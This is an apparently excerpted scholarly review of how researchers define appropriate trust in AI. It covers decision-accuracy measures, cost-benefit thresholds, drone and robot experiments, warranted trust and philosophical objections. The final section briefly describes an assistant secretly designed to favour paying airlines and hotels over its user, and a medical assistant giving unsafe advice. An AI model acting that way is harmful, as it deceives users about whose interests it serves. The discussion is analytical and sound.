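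Trust involves vulnerability, so people can show it only if something depends on their choice. Mehrotra and colleagues list the leaf experiment as one of two studies that do not discuss risk in their methods, and find it hard to argue that the participants in such studies demonstrated trust at all. This is slightly unfair to Yang and colleagues, who do name risk among the factors they controlled, but don't say what the risk was. Participants received their normal salary for the time, and the worst consequence of a bad decision seems to have been a message telling them so.

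### From trust to decision accuracy

Within a year, Wang and Yin (2021) had defined appropriate trust without reference to perception. *Are Explanations Helpful?* defines it as the fraction of tasks in which people used a model's correct prediction or did not use a wrong one. In the words that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, this is "effectively participants' final decision accuracy". Their table contains a similar definition from Liu, Lai and Tan, who add the cases in which people rightly agree with an AI to those in which they rightly disagree.

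The definition is better because it now describes what is being measured. It also expresses the rule in the top left and bottom right cells of Yang and colleagues' table as a single number.

However, appropriate trust is equivalent to accuracy only for some tasks. Wang and Yin gave people questions with two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer had found the right one. In one task, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. When a leaf could belong to any of ten species, a participant who correctly rejects "hazel" shows appropriate trust but may still not know which species it is.

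Even where the equation holds, a single score can rise for the wrong reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They measured appropriate reliance by whether the final decision was correct, which they note is the same as the joint performance of the human and the AI in a task like theirs. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict scored 61.8%. Those who also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, with an explanation for each, scored 66.9%.

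The second group scored higher mainly because its participants agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They followed correct advice in 77.4% of cases, against 67.8% in the first group, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors, 35.4% against 43.8%. If they had agreed every time, they would have scored 75%, more than any group in the experiment achieved.

The leaf experiment holds up better under the same analysis. Yang and colleagues reported overtrust and undertrust separately, and both fell with photographs. A general increase in agreement would have lowered undertrust but raised overtrust, so these participants got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

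### Measuring usefulness instead

Dustin Arendt, one of the four people who wrote Yang et al. (2020), soon co-wrote a paper that argued against measuring trust in this kind of study at all. In that paper, *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) call the focus on trust in research on explanations "too narrow". According to their history of the field, developers first built explanations to persuade sceptical customers to accept their systems, and researchers kept treating trust as the goal out of habit. They see the turn to appropriate trust, which they date to a US defence research programme announced in 2016, as an improvement that did not go far enough.

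Davis and colleagues propose instead to test whether people perform a task better with an explanation than without it. Researchers can do this even though nobody has a correct explanation to compare the given one with. If people don't perform better, the claim that the explanation is useful has failed. Davis and colleagues think trust should come later, as people learn from experience that a system works, because an explanation designed to produce trust directly might inflate it beyond what the system deserves. They would therefore measure trust only in long-term studies of whole systems in real use.

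They cite the leaf experiment as an example of their own approach. In their account, people who had recommendations and explanations outperformed both the classifier alone and people who had only recommendations, which is strong evidence that the explanations were useful. This description doesn't rely on how anyone perceived the classifier, and I think it leaves out little or nothing in the data.

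In the abstract on the laboratory's website, Yang and colleagues write that the combination of person, classifier and understandable explanation made better decisions than "the classifier and human alone". Davis and colleagues correct this overstatement, pointing out that the experiment had no condition in which people worked without the classifier. The researchers had left it out because they did not expect people to be able to name the leaves.

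The new account still uses the idea of trust. Davis and colleagues recommend a task in which people accept or reject a model's decisions, scored by the accuracy of the final decisions. They say this task "effectively calibrates the users' appropriate trust in the model". They also observe that people without explanations did about as well as the classifier alone, and call this "indicative of overtrust".

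That verdict shows why it matters whether trust is measured as a belief or through decisions. Matching the classifier's score does not prove that people followed it every time, since someone who wrongly rejects one correct recommendation and rightly rejects one incorrect one also makes 20 good decisions out of 27. But suppose they did. They had been told that the classifier was usually right, they could not identify the leaves themselves, and they had no explanation to help them spot a mistake. Following it gave them a 74% chance of a good decision each time, compared with 26% for rejecting it. The table would still count seven of the 27 trials as overtrust, even though their trust could have been exactly right by the definition printed beside it.

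## Weighing benefits against risks

Anyone who could not spot the leaf classifier's mistakes was sensible to follow it every time. Under another family of definitions, such trust would be appropriate because it leads to the better bet given what the person stands to gain and lose. Mehrotra and colleagues report that psychologists understand appropriate trust this way, as trust "based on a rational assessment of the risks and benefits".

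### Trust as a bet

In the early 1980s the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, compared deciding to trust someone with deciding to place a bet. In one of his examples, a London banker at Hambros had minutes on a Friday afternoon to decide whether to lend a Norwegian shipowner £200,000. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release the owner's repaired ship without payment, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. The banker agreed to the loan over the telephone, with nothing signed.

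In Coleman's account, the banker should lend if the chance that the shipowner will repay, divided by the chance that he will default, is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. If the loan was worth £10,000 to Hambros in interest and future business, the banker needed to be more than 95% sure of repayment.

The same rule works for advice from an AI system. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is correct, *B* the gain from following correct advice and *C* the cost of following wrong advice. Suppose for now that ignoring the advice brings neither gain nor loss. On average, following it brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is greater than zero when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

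*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is a threshold. If a mistake loses three times as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 0.75. Someone whose system is right 80% of the time should then follow it, and will gain 0.2*B* per decision on average. If a mistake loses nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9, and she would lose *B* per decision on average by following the same system. Her belief that the system is right 80% of the time is equally accurate in both cases.

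Coleman stated his rule for people who neither dislike risk nor enjoy it. Someone who dreads a large loss can still use the formula if *C* measures how bad the loss would be for her rather than the money lost. Guo and colleagues use a related idea when they compare people's reliance on AI with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker.

### Doing the task oneself

Ignoring advice is seldom free, because someone still has to do the task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a threshold for a person who can either accept a recommendation or solve the problem herself. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the problem herself costs a further λ points in time and effort, whether or not she gets it right. If she would be right with probability *a*, she should accept the recommendation when its chance of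 being correct is at least:

*a* − λ / (1 + β)

If solving a problem herself takes no effort, a person should go with whoever is more likely to be right, whatever the stakes, because the penalty for a mistake is the same whoever makes it. Effort lowers the accuracy that advice needs before she should accept it, but this effect shrinks as the penalty grows. Suppose she never makes a mistake, earns 1 point for each correct answer and spends effort worth half a point on each problem. If a mistake loses her 1 point, she should accept advice that is 80% likely to be correct, because the threshold is 75%. If a mistake loses her 9 points, the threshold is 95% and she should do the work herself.

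A person may also be worse at the task than the system. When a mistake loses nine times what a correct decision gains, following a system that is right 80% of the time loses *B* per decision on average. But someone who is right only 70% of the time on her own would lose 2*B*, even before counting her effort, so she should follow the system if she can't avoid the decision.

Bansal and colleagues also argue that the most accurate system is not always the best one to work with. People will redo the uncertain cases anyway, so they may gain more from a system that does well on the cases they leave to it. In a simulation with artificial data, training a simple classifier to maximise the joint payoff cut its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the expected payoff. On all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, the payoff measured against the correct answers fell.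 No people took part, and the simulated user always followed the rule above.

### Tasks a robot does better or more safely

Degachi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) write in *Practising Appropriate Trust in Human-Centred AI Design* that two earlier papers, one about military robots and one about an inspection drone, focus on balancing benefits and risks. That description fits the first paper better than the second, but neither defines appropriate trust by weighing gains against losses.

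In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) agree with Lee and See that designers should not simply maximise trust. Appropriate trust limits the bad outcomes of both misuse and disuse. People maintain it when they give the robot the tasks it "performs better or safer" and keep for themselves the tasks it performs poorly.

The paper's examples show why the definition includes safety. A soldier might always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however confident he is of disarming it himself. On a patrol among civilians, where goals compete and conditions are uncertain, he might take the lead instead. Ososky and colleagues also mention a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue his robot. They tell the story to show how readily people treat machines as living things, but it is also an example of someone taking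 a risk that outweighed the benefit.

A robot doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth using. Ososky and colleagues cite a survey in which military and rescue robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. They think people can work with such robots if the robots behave predictably and people know the robots' limits.

The "better or safer" definition does not settle the choice when one team member is better and the other is safer. Suppose a technician disarms 95% of bombs and a robot disarms 70%, but no soldier dies when the robot fails. A commander has to weigh the damage from more explosions against the risk to the technician's life, and the definition gives no method for doing so. Reserving the robot's weak tasks for people is also a poor rule when people are even worse at them, a possibility that Ososky and colleagues raise. They end by recommending that people calibrate their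 trust to the robot's capabilities and the context of the task.

### Two experiments with a drone

The second paper has less to do with benefits and risks. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, begin with the familiar idea that a user's estimate of a system's reliability should equal its actual reliability. Because they find that estimate hard to measure, they bring in the user's own chance of success and redefine the two errors:

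- **Overtrust:** the user thinks the system is more likely to succeed than she is, but she is more likely to succeed.
- **Undertrust:** the user thinks she is more likely to succeed than the system, but the system is more likely to succeed.

Researchers can infer whether a user thinks she or the AI system is better at a task from whether she hands it over. They then need to know only which one is actually better.

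The new definition changes who counts as overtrusting. Suppose a user believes that a drone is 99% reliable when it is actually 90% reliable. If she would succeed only 75% of the time herself, she doesn't count as overtrusting it, because the drone is still the better choice. Another user might know that a drone is only 50% reliable but think she would do even worse, when she would actually succeed 85% of the time. If she hands over the task, she counts as overtrusting the drone, even though she misjudged only her own ability.

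Okamura and Yamada used an online drone simulator to test a way to correct such errors. At each checkpoint along a route, participants either let the drone look for potholes or inspected a photograph of the road themselves. The drone was 90% reliable in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50%, as an on-screen indicator showed. Participants knew that people got about 75% of manual inspections right on average.

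If participants kept choosing the drone during the storm, four of the five groups received a prompt to reconsider. The prompt was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea", depending on the group. The fifth group received no prompt. Okamura and Yamada analysed the results of 116 of the 194 participants. The other 78 flew the drone off course and ran out of time.

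Without a prompt, participants made 15% of their inspections by hand in good weather and 22% in the storm, which was not a statistically significant change. With the written message, the share rose from 17% to 63%. With the other prompts, it rose to between 37% and 42%, but only the written message led to significantly more manual inspection than no prompt. In the storm, participants who saw the message got 72% of inspections right and those without a prompt got 60% right, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The written message did significantly improve a separate measure of how well people and drone together told potholes from clear road.

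Some choices that the program flagged as overtrust may have been sensible attempts to finish on time. The goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. Okamura and Yamada expected each flight between checkpoints to take 10 seconds, an automatic inspection 10 seconds and a manual one 15 seconds. At that pace, someone who used automatic inspection in good weather and inspected the remaining checkpoints by hand would have needed 520 seconds.

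But the prompts also worked when participants had plenty of time. In a second experiment in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), 70 people had 20 minutes to inspect 24 checkpoints and took about nine minutes on average. This time the written message also appeared when participants kept inspecting by hand even though the drone was more reliable. The weather changed twice, and the table shows the share of manual inspections in each period.

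| Order of weather | Prompt | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, storm, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, storm, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Storm, good, storm | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Storm, good, storm | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

At the first change of weather, only the groups with prompts changed their behaviour significantly. By the second storm, some participants without prompts had learned to switch on their own. Neither experiment measured what people believed about the drone, so it is unclear whether the prompts changed their trust or just indicated which button to press.

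Okamura and Yamada discuss benefits and drawbacks only as a limitation of their method. They note that people may rely on automation because they believe the time and effort it can save outweigh its drawbacks. In the first paper, they suggest multiplying the user's chance of success by a number below 1 if she would rather be doing something else. In the second, they suggest comparing expected utilities instead of success rates, which would take into account how good success would be and how bad failure would be. That would turn their test into the better-bet test, but they leave the values for future research.

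Degachi and colleagues later cite Okamura and Yamada's first paper as an example of understanding appropriate trust through "system competence", which describes the paper better. The review by Mehrotra and colleagues, which shares several authors with Degachi's paper, lists both the robot and the drone definitions under system performance or reliability.

### Comparing life with and without the system

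The *Trust Us* model, by Wisniewski and colleagues, leads to a definition that does weigh gains against losses. In the model, a person's intention to rely on a system depends on her attitude to it and on perceived risk. "Risk" has an unusually broad meaning here, covering everything that might happen if she does without the system, including good outcomes.

Wisniewski and colleagues compare two drives to work. In the first, traffic is normal and the driver has left enough time, but an outdated navigation system suggests local roads that may be jammed by the time she reaches them. In the second, an accident has blocked every lane of the motorway, and a modern system that forecasts traffic suggests taking the next exit. She should ignore the first suggestion and follow the second. Her goal matters too, since arriving late is worse before an important meeting than on the day before a long weekend.

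Trust is appropriate in this model when the driver decides to rely on a system she should rely on, and distrust is appropriate when she decides against a system she should not rely on. Wisniewski and colleagues prefer this definition to those that compare only perceived and actual trustworthiness, because even a driver who judges her navigation system accurately can choose the wrong route.

The model is less clear about how to compare the two sets of outcomes. Wisniewski and colleagues judge the first drive by the most likely outcome of each choice, which can mislead when an unlikely outcome is very harmful. Following advice that is 80% likely to be correct will most likely turn out well, but it is still a bad choice if a mistake would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good. They also give risk aversion as a possible cause of inappropriate trust, but a driver who would lose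 her job if she were late again has a good reason to choose the more predictable route.

### Good choices from bad estimates

Critics could object that the better-bet test defines appropriate use rather than appropriate trust. The table below shows what three users would do with a system that is right 80% of the time if each applied the threshold rule to her own estimate of its accuracy.

| User's estimate | Mistake costs three times the gain (threshold 75%) | Mistake costs nine times the gain (threshold 90%) |
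|---|---|---|
| 60% | Declines, wrongly | Declines, rightly |
| 80% | Relies, rightly | Declines, rightly |
| 95% | Relies, rightly | Relies, wrongly |

Only the user with the accurate estimate chooses well at both levels of stakes. The others each choose well at one, so a good choice doesn't prove that someone judged the system accurately.

As with Yang and colleagues' table, the objection is weaker if trust is a willingness rather than an attitude. Wisniewski and colleagues treat trust as a willingness in their definition of appropriate trust.

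If trust is an attitude, the objection holds, because the user who estimates 95% overtrusts the system even when she makes the right choice. But the threshold still shows how accurate her estimate needs to be for her to choose correctly. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, any estimate above 75% leads her to the right choice, but if it does nine times as much, an estimate of 95% leads her to the wrong one.

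### Who bears the risk

Misplaced trust in an AI system can harm people other than its user. Degachi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer with an AI credit-scoring system. If she overtrusts it, she may approve an applicant who then defaults, costing the lender money. If she dismisses its scores without looking into them, she may unjustly refuse loans to other applicants.

Suppose the system recommends refusing an application because it predicts that the applicant would default, and this prediction has an 80% chance of being right. The invented amounts below show how the threshold depends on whose gains and losses the officer counts.

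| Whose gains and losses count | Gain if refusal is correct | Cost if refusal is wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | £5,000 | £1,000 | 17% |
| Applicant | £5,000 | £25,000 | 83% |
| Both | £10,000 | £26,000 | 72% |

Following the advice is a good bet for the lender but a bad one for the applicant. It is also a good bet for the two combined, but adding their amounts treats the lender's savings as making up for the applicant's losses, and the formula can't show whether that is fair.

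The officer may also have interests of her own. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep her own answer or switch to an AI system's. If nobody can see which she chooses, she should switch whenever the system is more likely to be right. If her employer penalises visible reliance on AI, she may keep her answer even when switching would make her more accurate. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the penalty is as bad for her as a 10-point drop in accuracy. If she is 75% sure of her own answer, she will keep it, which is better for her but gives her employer less accurate work.

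People can also transfer a risk without changing the system. Coleman distinguishes advisers, who lose only credibility if they recommend trusting the wrong person, from guarantors, who lose money. Hambros acted as a guarantor, so the Amsterdam bank could pay the shipyard without judging the shipowner. The maker of an AI system could do something similar by covering two thirds of the cost of its mistakes. For a user whose mistakes cost nine times the gain, the cost would fall to three times the gain, and the accuracy she needs from the system would fall from 90% to 75%. It would then be reasonable for her to rely on a system that is right 80% of the time.

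People who bear the risks of an AI system could also have a say in how it works. Degachi and colleagues held workshops in which 13 graduate students planned an AI tool to help doctors and patients manage diabetes. One participant suggested involving patient groups so that the design would reflect patients' needs as well as doctors'. Participants also discussed the imbalance of power between individual patients and organisations such as health insurers and food companies.

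### When the costs are unknown

People often don't know what they stand to gain or lose. The Hambros banker knew the possible loss exactly but could only guess at the value of the shipowner's future business. Coleman also describes a farmer who baled a new neighbour's hay before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the fuel. Coleman suggests that the farmer expected help in return one day, but he could not have said what it would be worth.

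A rough estimate of the benefits and harms is often enough, because the exact amounts matter only near the threshold where the decision changes. If a system is right 80% of the time and declining its advice does no harm, relying on it is worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a mistake is less than four times the benefit of a correct answer. Someone who is sure that the harm is no more than twice the benefit doesn't need a better estimate. Coleman similarly argues that people look for information that will move their probability estimate well away from the point where the decision could go either way.

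Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the gains and losses themselves. Mehrotra and colleagues found that almost half of the 46 user studies they reviewed represented risk with points that participants could earn or lose, and about a fifth used bonus payments. Only one involved a physically risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling. A doctor or loan officer has no such scoring system, and for some decisions nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

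## Trust held for the right reasons

Suppose a woman uses an online program that checks tax returns for mistakes. She thinks it catches 80% of them, and it does. But she has never tested it, read a review or asked anyone about it, and trusts it only because its website looks polished. Her trust is appropriate by the definitions discussed so far, because her estimate matches the program's performance, and the program may well be worth using. Yet she would have trusted it just as much if it had caught only 40% of mistakes, because the website would have looked the same.

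Some researchers think that appropriate trust needs the right cause, or good reasons, as well as the right level. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can properly trust software.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues give the best-known account of this kind in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, a contract is some specified behaviour, and a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

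Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts an AI model because it has a good interface. Developers with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. Making the model worse would leave this person's trust unchanged, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model never makes a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

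One proposed way to find out how much trust is warranted is to measure it, change the system's real trustworthiness, and measure trust again. Researchers could handicap the system, improve its predictions or replace it with one that is always right. A larger change in trust means that more of the original trust was warranted.

This experiment can mislead if users can't learn about the change. Suppose a man trusts the tax program because an independent laboratory tested it. If researchers secretly make the program worse, his trust won't change until he notices a mistake. But his trust was warranted under the definition, because a worse program would have done worse in the laboratory. A fair experiment would repeat the laboratory's test on the altered program and show him the new result. The loose antenna cable on the Royal Majesty accidentally created the same experiment. The officers' trust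 didn't change, although it came at least partly from the GPS's years of accurate positions.

Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when a person understands how the system reaches its decisions and thinks the reasoning is sound. Similarly, a patient might trust a doctor because the doctor cites respectable studies. Non-experts find it hard to form this kind of trust, because even a simple, readable model doesn't help someone who doesn't know what sound reasoning about the task would look like. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. If the laboratory used only the returns of salaried employees, its result is weak evidence of how the program will handle a landlord's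 return.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a record is enough to justify trust when nobody can explain how the system works. Baron argues that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis. Fan replies that the system's opacity rules out appropriate trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Trust in such a system can also be warranted as Jacovi and colleagues define it, since extrinsic trust doesn't depend on an explanation.

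Explanations can even attract people without revealing anything about how a system decides. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots gave advice on each. The first recommended the option that best fitted the participant's values, as measured by a questionnaire, and argued from those values. Only the recommendation fitted the participant's values in the second chatbot's advice, and only the reasons did in the third's. When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they picked the third most often, in 40% of cases.

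However, the researchers had an AI model write the replies in advance, arguing for each option from each of two competing values, so the stated reasons did not lead to the recommendation. Any trust they created was no better warranted than trust in a website because it looks polished. The study measured preferences between advisers, not trust, and the preference for matching reasons weakened when participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks. They wanted none of the three chatbots in 12% of choices about a consultation and 38% of choices about letting a chatbot act on their behalf.

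### Warranted but too high

Trust can respond to a system's trustworthiness and still be too high or too low. Suppose the man who reads the laboratory's results always adds 15 percentage points to them, because he assumes the developer has fixed some faults since the test. The table compares his estimates with those of the woman who judges by the website.

| Mistakes the program catches | Her estimate | His estimate |
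|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 55% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% |

When the program catches 80% of mistakes, her trust matches its performance exactly and he overtrusts it. But his trust is warranted, because it rises and falls point for point with the program's performance, while hers never changes. The experiment proposed by Jacovi and colleagues would detect that only his trust responds to performance, but not that he trusts the program too much. Their definition also does not require trust to rise with performance. Someone who trusted a chatbot more as it became less accurate, because it also began to sound more confident, would satisfy its wording.

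Jacovi and colleagues compare warranted trust to calibrated trust, so they seem to have expected trust with the right cause to also be at the right level. This holds if trust and trustworthiness are both all-or-nothing, because a program that can't keep a contract then has no trustworthiness to cause trust. When both come in degrees, trust can have the right cause but the wrong level. According to Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, researchers who want to calibrate trust in contracts must choose the contracts, measure the system's trustworthiness in each on a continuous scale, and measure people's trust. They found no structured approach to this in the literature, except for simple contracts such as a stated accuracy.

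A stricter definition could require trust to stay at the right level when the system changes. Neither the man's trust nor the woman's would meet it.

Mehrotra and colleagues prefer a looser definition, in which trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. They conclude that "not all appropriate trust needs to be warranted". In their example, a shopping website's attractive design leads a visitor to trust its content, although she has little evidence about the quality of the products. They don't say whether the products are good, but by their definition her trust would be appropriate only if it happened to match how trustworthy the website was.

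A lucky match does no harm for a single tax return or purchase, but it is a poor basis for the next decision because the woman would also trust a bad program with an equally good website. Developers also update AI systems without changing how they look, so her estimate could suddenly become wrong. The cause of trust matters even more to anyone deciding how to present a system to the public. If only the match mattered, a company whose customers trusted its product too little could solve the problem with a more attractive website.

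### Good reasons and good luck

The woman might reply that polished websites usually belong to companies that can afford good programs. This is evidence, though not very strong, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that the correlation exists. Her trust is still unwarranted by their definition, because making the program worse would not change the website. A person can therefore have some reason to trust a system even when its trustworthiness does not cause her trust.

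Philosophers draw a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, which is mainly about trust between people, describes trust as justified when it is rational, for example because good evidence supports it, and as well-grounded when the trusted person really is trustworthy. Someone fooled by a skilful fraud may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Trust that matches a person's trustworthiness only by luck is well-grounded but not justified.

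Internalists think trust is justified only if people are able to know their reasons for it. One of them, Russell Hardin, describes a rational person as making a rough estimate of someone's trustworthiness and correcting it as new evidence arrives. Externalists think it is enough that a reliable process produced the trust, even if the person can't describe it. They point out that reasons for trust can be too subtle or too numerous to list, as when someone picks up on another person's body language. Their critics answer that when a lot is at stake, people ought to be able to defend their decision to trust. Warranted trust is closer to the externalist view, since a user need not know what caused her trust.

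The philosopher Annette Baier proposed an externalist test in 1986. She asked whether trust would survive if one party learned what the other was relying on to maintain it. Customers of the tax program would probably trust it less if they learned that the company was counting on the look of its website to keep them, but not if they learned that it was counting on its published error rates. The test is hard to apply because people often can't investigate the other party's motives without ceasing to trust that party.

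Onora O'Neill's idea of well-placed trust also requires choice. In the passage that Mehrotra and colleagues quote, she writes that only people who "understand what is proposed", and who can use that understanding to choose or refuse, give well-placed trust. The bank analyst in Zuboff's study had to use a system whether she trusted it or not, so she could not have placed her trust well in O'Neill's sense, however accurate the system was. Baier's standard for reasonable trust is easier to meet. It requires good grounds for confidence in another's goodwill, or at least no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. A new customer who knows nothing about the tax company could meet this standard simply by having no good grounds to expect either.

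According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust can be rational because the other party is likely to be trustworthy (truth-directed) or because trusting them achieves something useful (end-directed). A patient in an emergency room may have little evidence about the doctor, but trusting him helps her stay calm. Parents may lend a teenager the car despite their doubts, hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible. Pamela Hieronymi objects that the usefulness of trust has no bearing on whether a person is trustworthy, so it can't support a belief that he is. Victoria McGeer argues that the parents' hope may make the teenager behave better. If it is likely to, their trust is also rational in the truth-directed sense.

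McGeer's argument is hard to apply to software, because a tax program does not catch more mistakes when its user has faith in it. The emergency-room argument applies more easily, because a patient who can't check a diagnostic program might also be calmer if she trusts it. But she would get this benefit from a bad program too, as long as she didn't find out it was bad. The gains in the threshold rule for accepting advice, by contrast, depended on how often the advice was correct. If end-directed reasons were enough, trust could be appropriate even when it far exceeded what the system's performance could support.

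### Can anyone trust a machine?

Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some further element. For Baier, that element explains why people who trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed her. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that trust involves optimism about the other person's goodwill and an expectation that the thought of being counted on will motivate him. She later dropped the part about goodwill, because a broad enough definition of it would cover almost any positive motive. In Katherine Hawley's theory, which leaves out motives, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and will do it. Hawley's partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, but if she has made no commitment to do so, he need not feel betrayed when she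 doesn't.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, uses theories of this kind to argue that AI cannot be trusted. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system has no goodwill, does not care that anyone is counting on it, and cannot bear moral responsibility. Ryan discusses a thought experiment by Tavani, who imagines telling the robot chauffeur of his self-driving car to go through a red light because his wife needs to reach a hospital. The robot refuses. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that calling this betrayal would be unfair because the robot's programming left it no other option.

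Stamatiou and Karakonstantis's *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* reaches the same conclusion, as does *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* about medicine. *Keep Trusting* reports that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

The dispute has practical consequences. Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy will help its makers avoid responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to excuse itself by saying the car made its own decision.

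In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) defend talk of trust in AI, arguing that people can trust a system in a derived sense by trusting those who designed or tested it. Ryan accepts that we can trust these people, but denies that doing so amounts to trusting the technology. Manzini and colleagues also observe that people often experience their relationship with AI as one of trust, even when they know it is a machine, and that this leaves them vulnerable. That is a good reason to study the experience, but it doesn't show that the machine is a suitable thing to trust, and Ryan would call such trust misplaced.

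Their remaining argument is that AI systems are too unpredictable for mere reliance, which implies regular behaviour, and that uncertainty is part of trust. This is less convincing, because people rely on weather forecasts that are often wrong, and that need not imply a relationship of trust with the forecasting model.

*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position, treating trust as a cluster of attitudes. Some require the trusted party to have feelings or moral standing, but others do not, including an unquestioning attitude in which a person stops asking whether something is doing its job. People can clearly have this attitude toward AI.

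Unquestioning trust is hard to reconcile with warranted trust, however. A person who has stopped questioning a system will be slow to notice that it has become worse, so her trust may not change when researchers alter the system. Philosophers have noticed the same tendency in trust between people. Someone who trusts her brother not to harm anyone, for example, will resist evidence that he has. Unquestioning trust in an AI system could perhaps still be warranted if something else kept it in line with the system's performance, such as an alert whenever the error rate rose.

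If Ryan is right, no level of trust in an AI system is appropriate, but most of the definitions in earlier sections would still apply to what he calls reliance. Ryan accepts that AI meets every condition of what he calls the rational account of trust, in which a person predicts whether the other party will perform. He classes this as reliance, a word he uses for both the expectation and the behaviour. People would still need to predict accurately whether a system will perform. The standards of Baier and O'Neill, which concern goodwill and understanding between people, would apply only to the people and companies behind the system.

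If trust is an unquestioning attitude, it is appropriate when a person can safely stop checking. In Hawley's theory, whether trust is appropriate depends on who made a commitment. A program can't commit itself to anything, but its developer can promise that it will work. Jacovi and colleagues based their idea of contracts partly on Hawley's work, and chose the word "contract" because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

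### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose a definition for AI assistants, which they describe as systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as organising a birthday party. Developers are central to this definition because Manzini and colleagues argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that both must deserve that trust. Jacovi and colleagues had set trust in developers aside as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover.

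| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | Has the skill to build such an assistant | Has the skill, motives and commitments to make it fit them |

Alignment here includes integrity and benevolence, two of the three qualities on which Mayer and colleagues based trustworthiness, so it covers cases that comparing trust with capability would miss. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. She may be right about how well it makes bookings, but her trust in its alignment is misplaced.

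An assistant can also be misaligned by accident. If a developer trains a medical assistant on posts from an internet forum where non-experts discuss their health, it may give advice that sounds convincing but is unsafe. The user may have assumed that the assistant was committed to her health as a doctor is.

The four conditions describe when an assistant deserves trust. Users can't see whether the conditions hold, so Manzini and colleagues also ask whether a user's evidence gives her good reasons to believe that they do. Such reasons make trust reasonable but don't oblige her to trust. If someone trusted an excellent assistant only because it had a friendly voice, her trust would be well-grounded but not justified. Manzini and colleagues still consider it acceptable for an AI tutor to have a friendly manner, which might make children more willing to work with it, as long as it doesn't give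 them false beliefs about the tutor's competence or alignment.

Users rarely know what a developer has designed an assistant to optimise, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside regulators. Such evidence would partly replace trust rather than support it. They compare the user to a hospital patient who knows nothing about her doctor's motives but has confidence in professional rules and certification. When a company's interests may conflict with its users', such assurances are safer than trust.

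The definition doesn't specify how much competence or alignment is enough. Every company that sells an assistant has some interests its users do not share, including profit. If any conflict of interest made trust unjustified, no one could justifiably trust a commercial assistant. Users therefore need to know which conflicts, if any, are acceptable.

### Appropriate distrust

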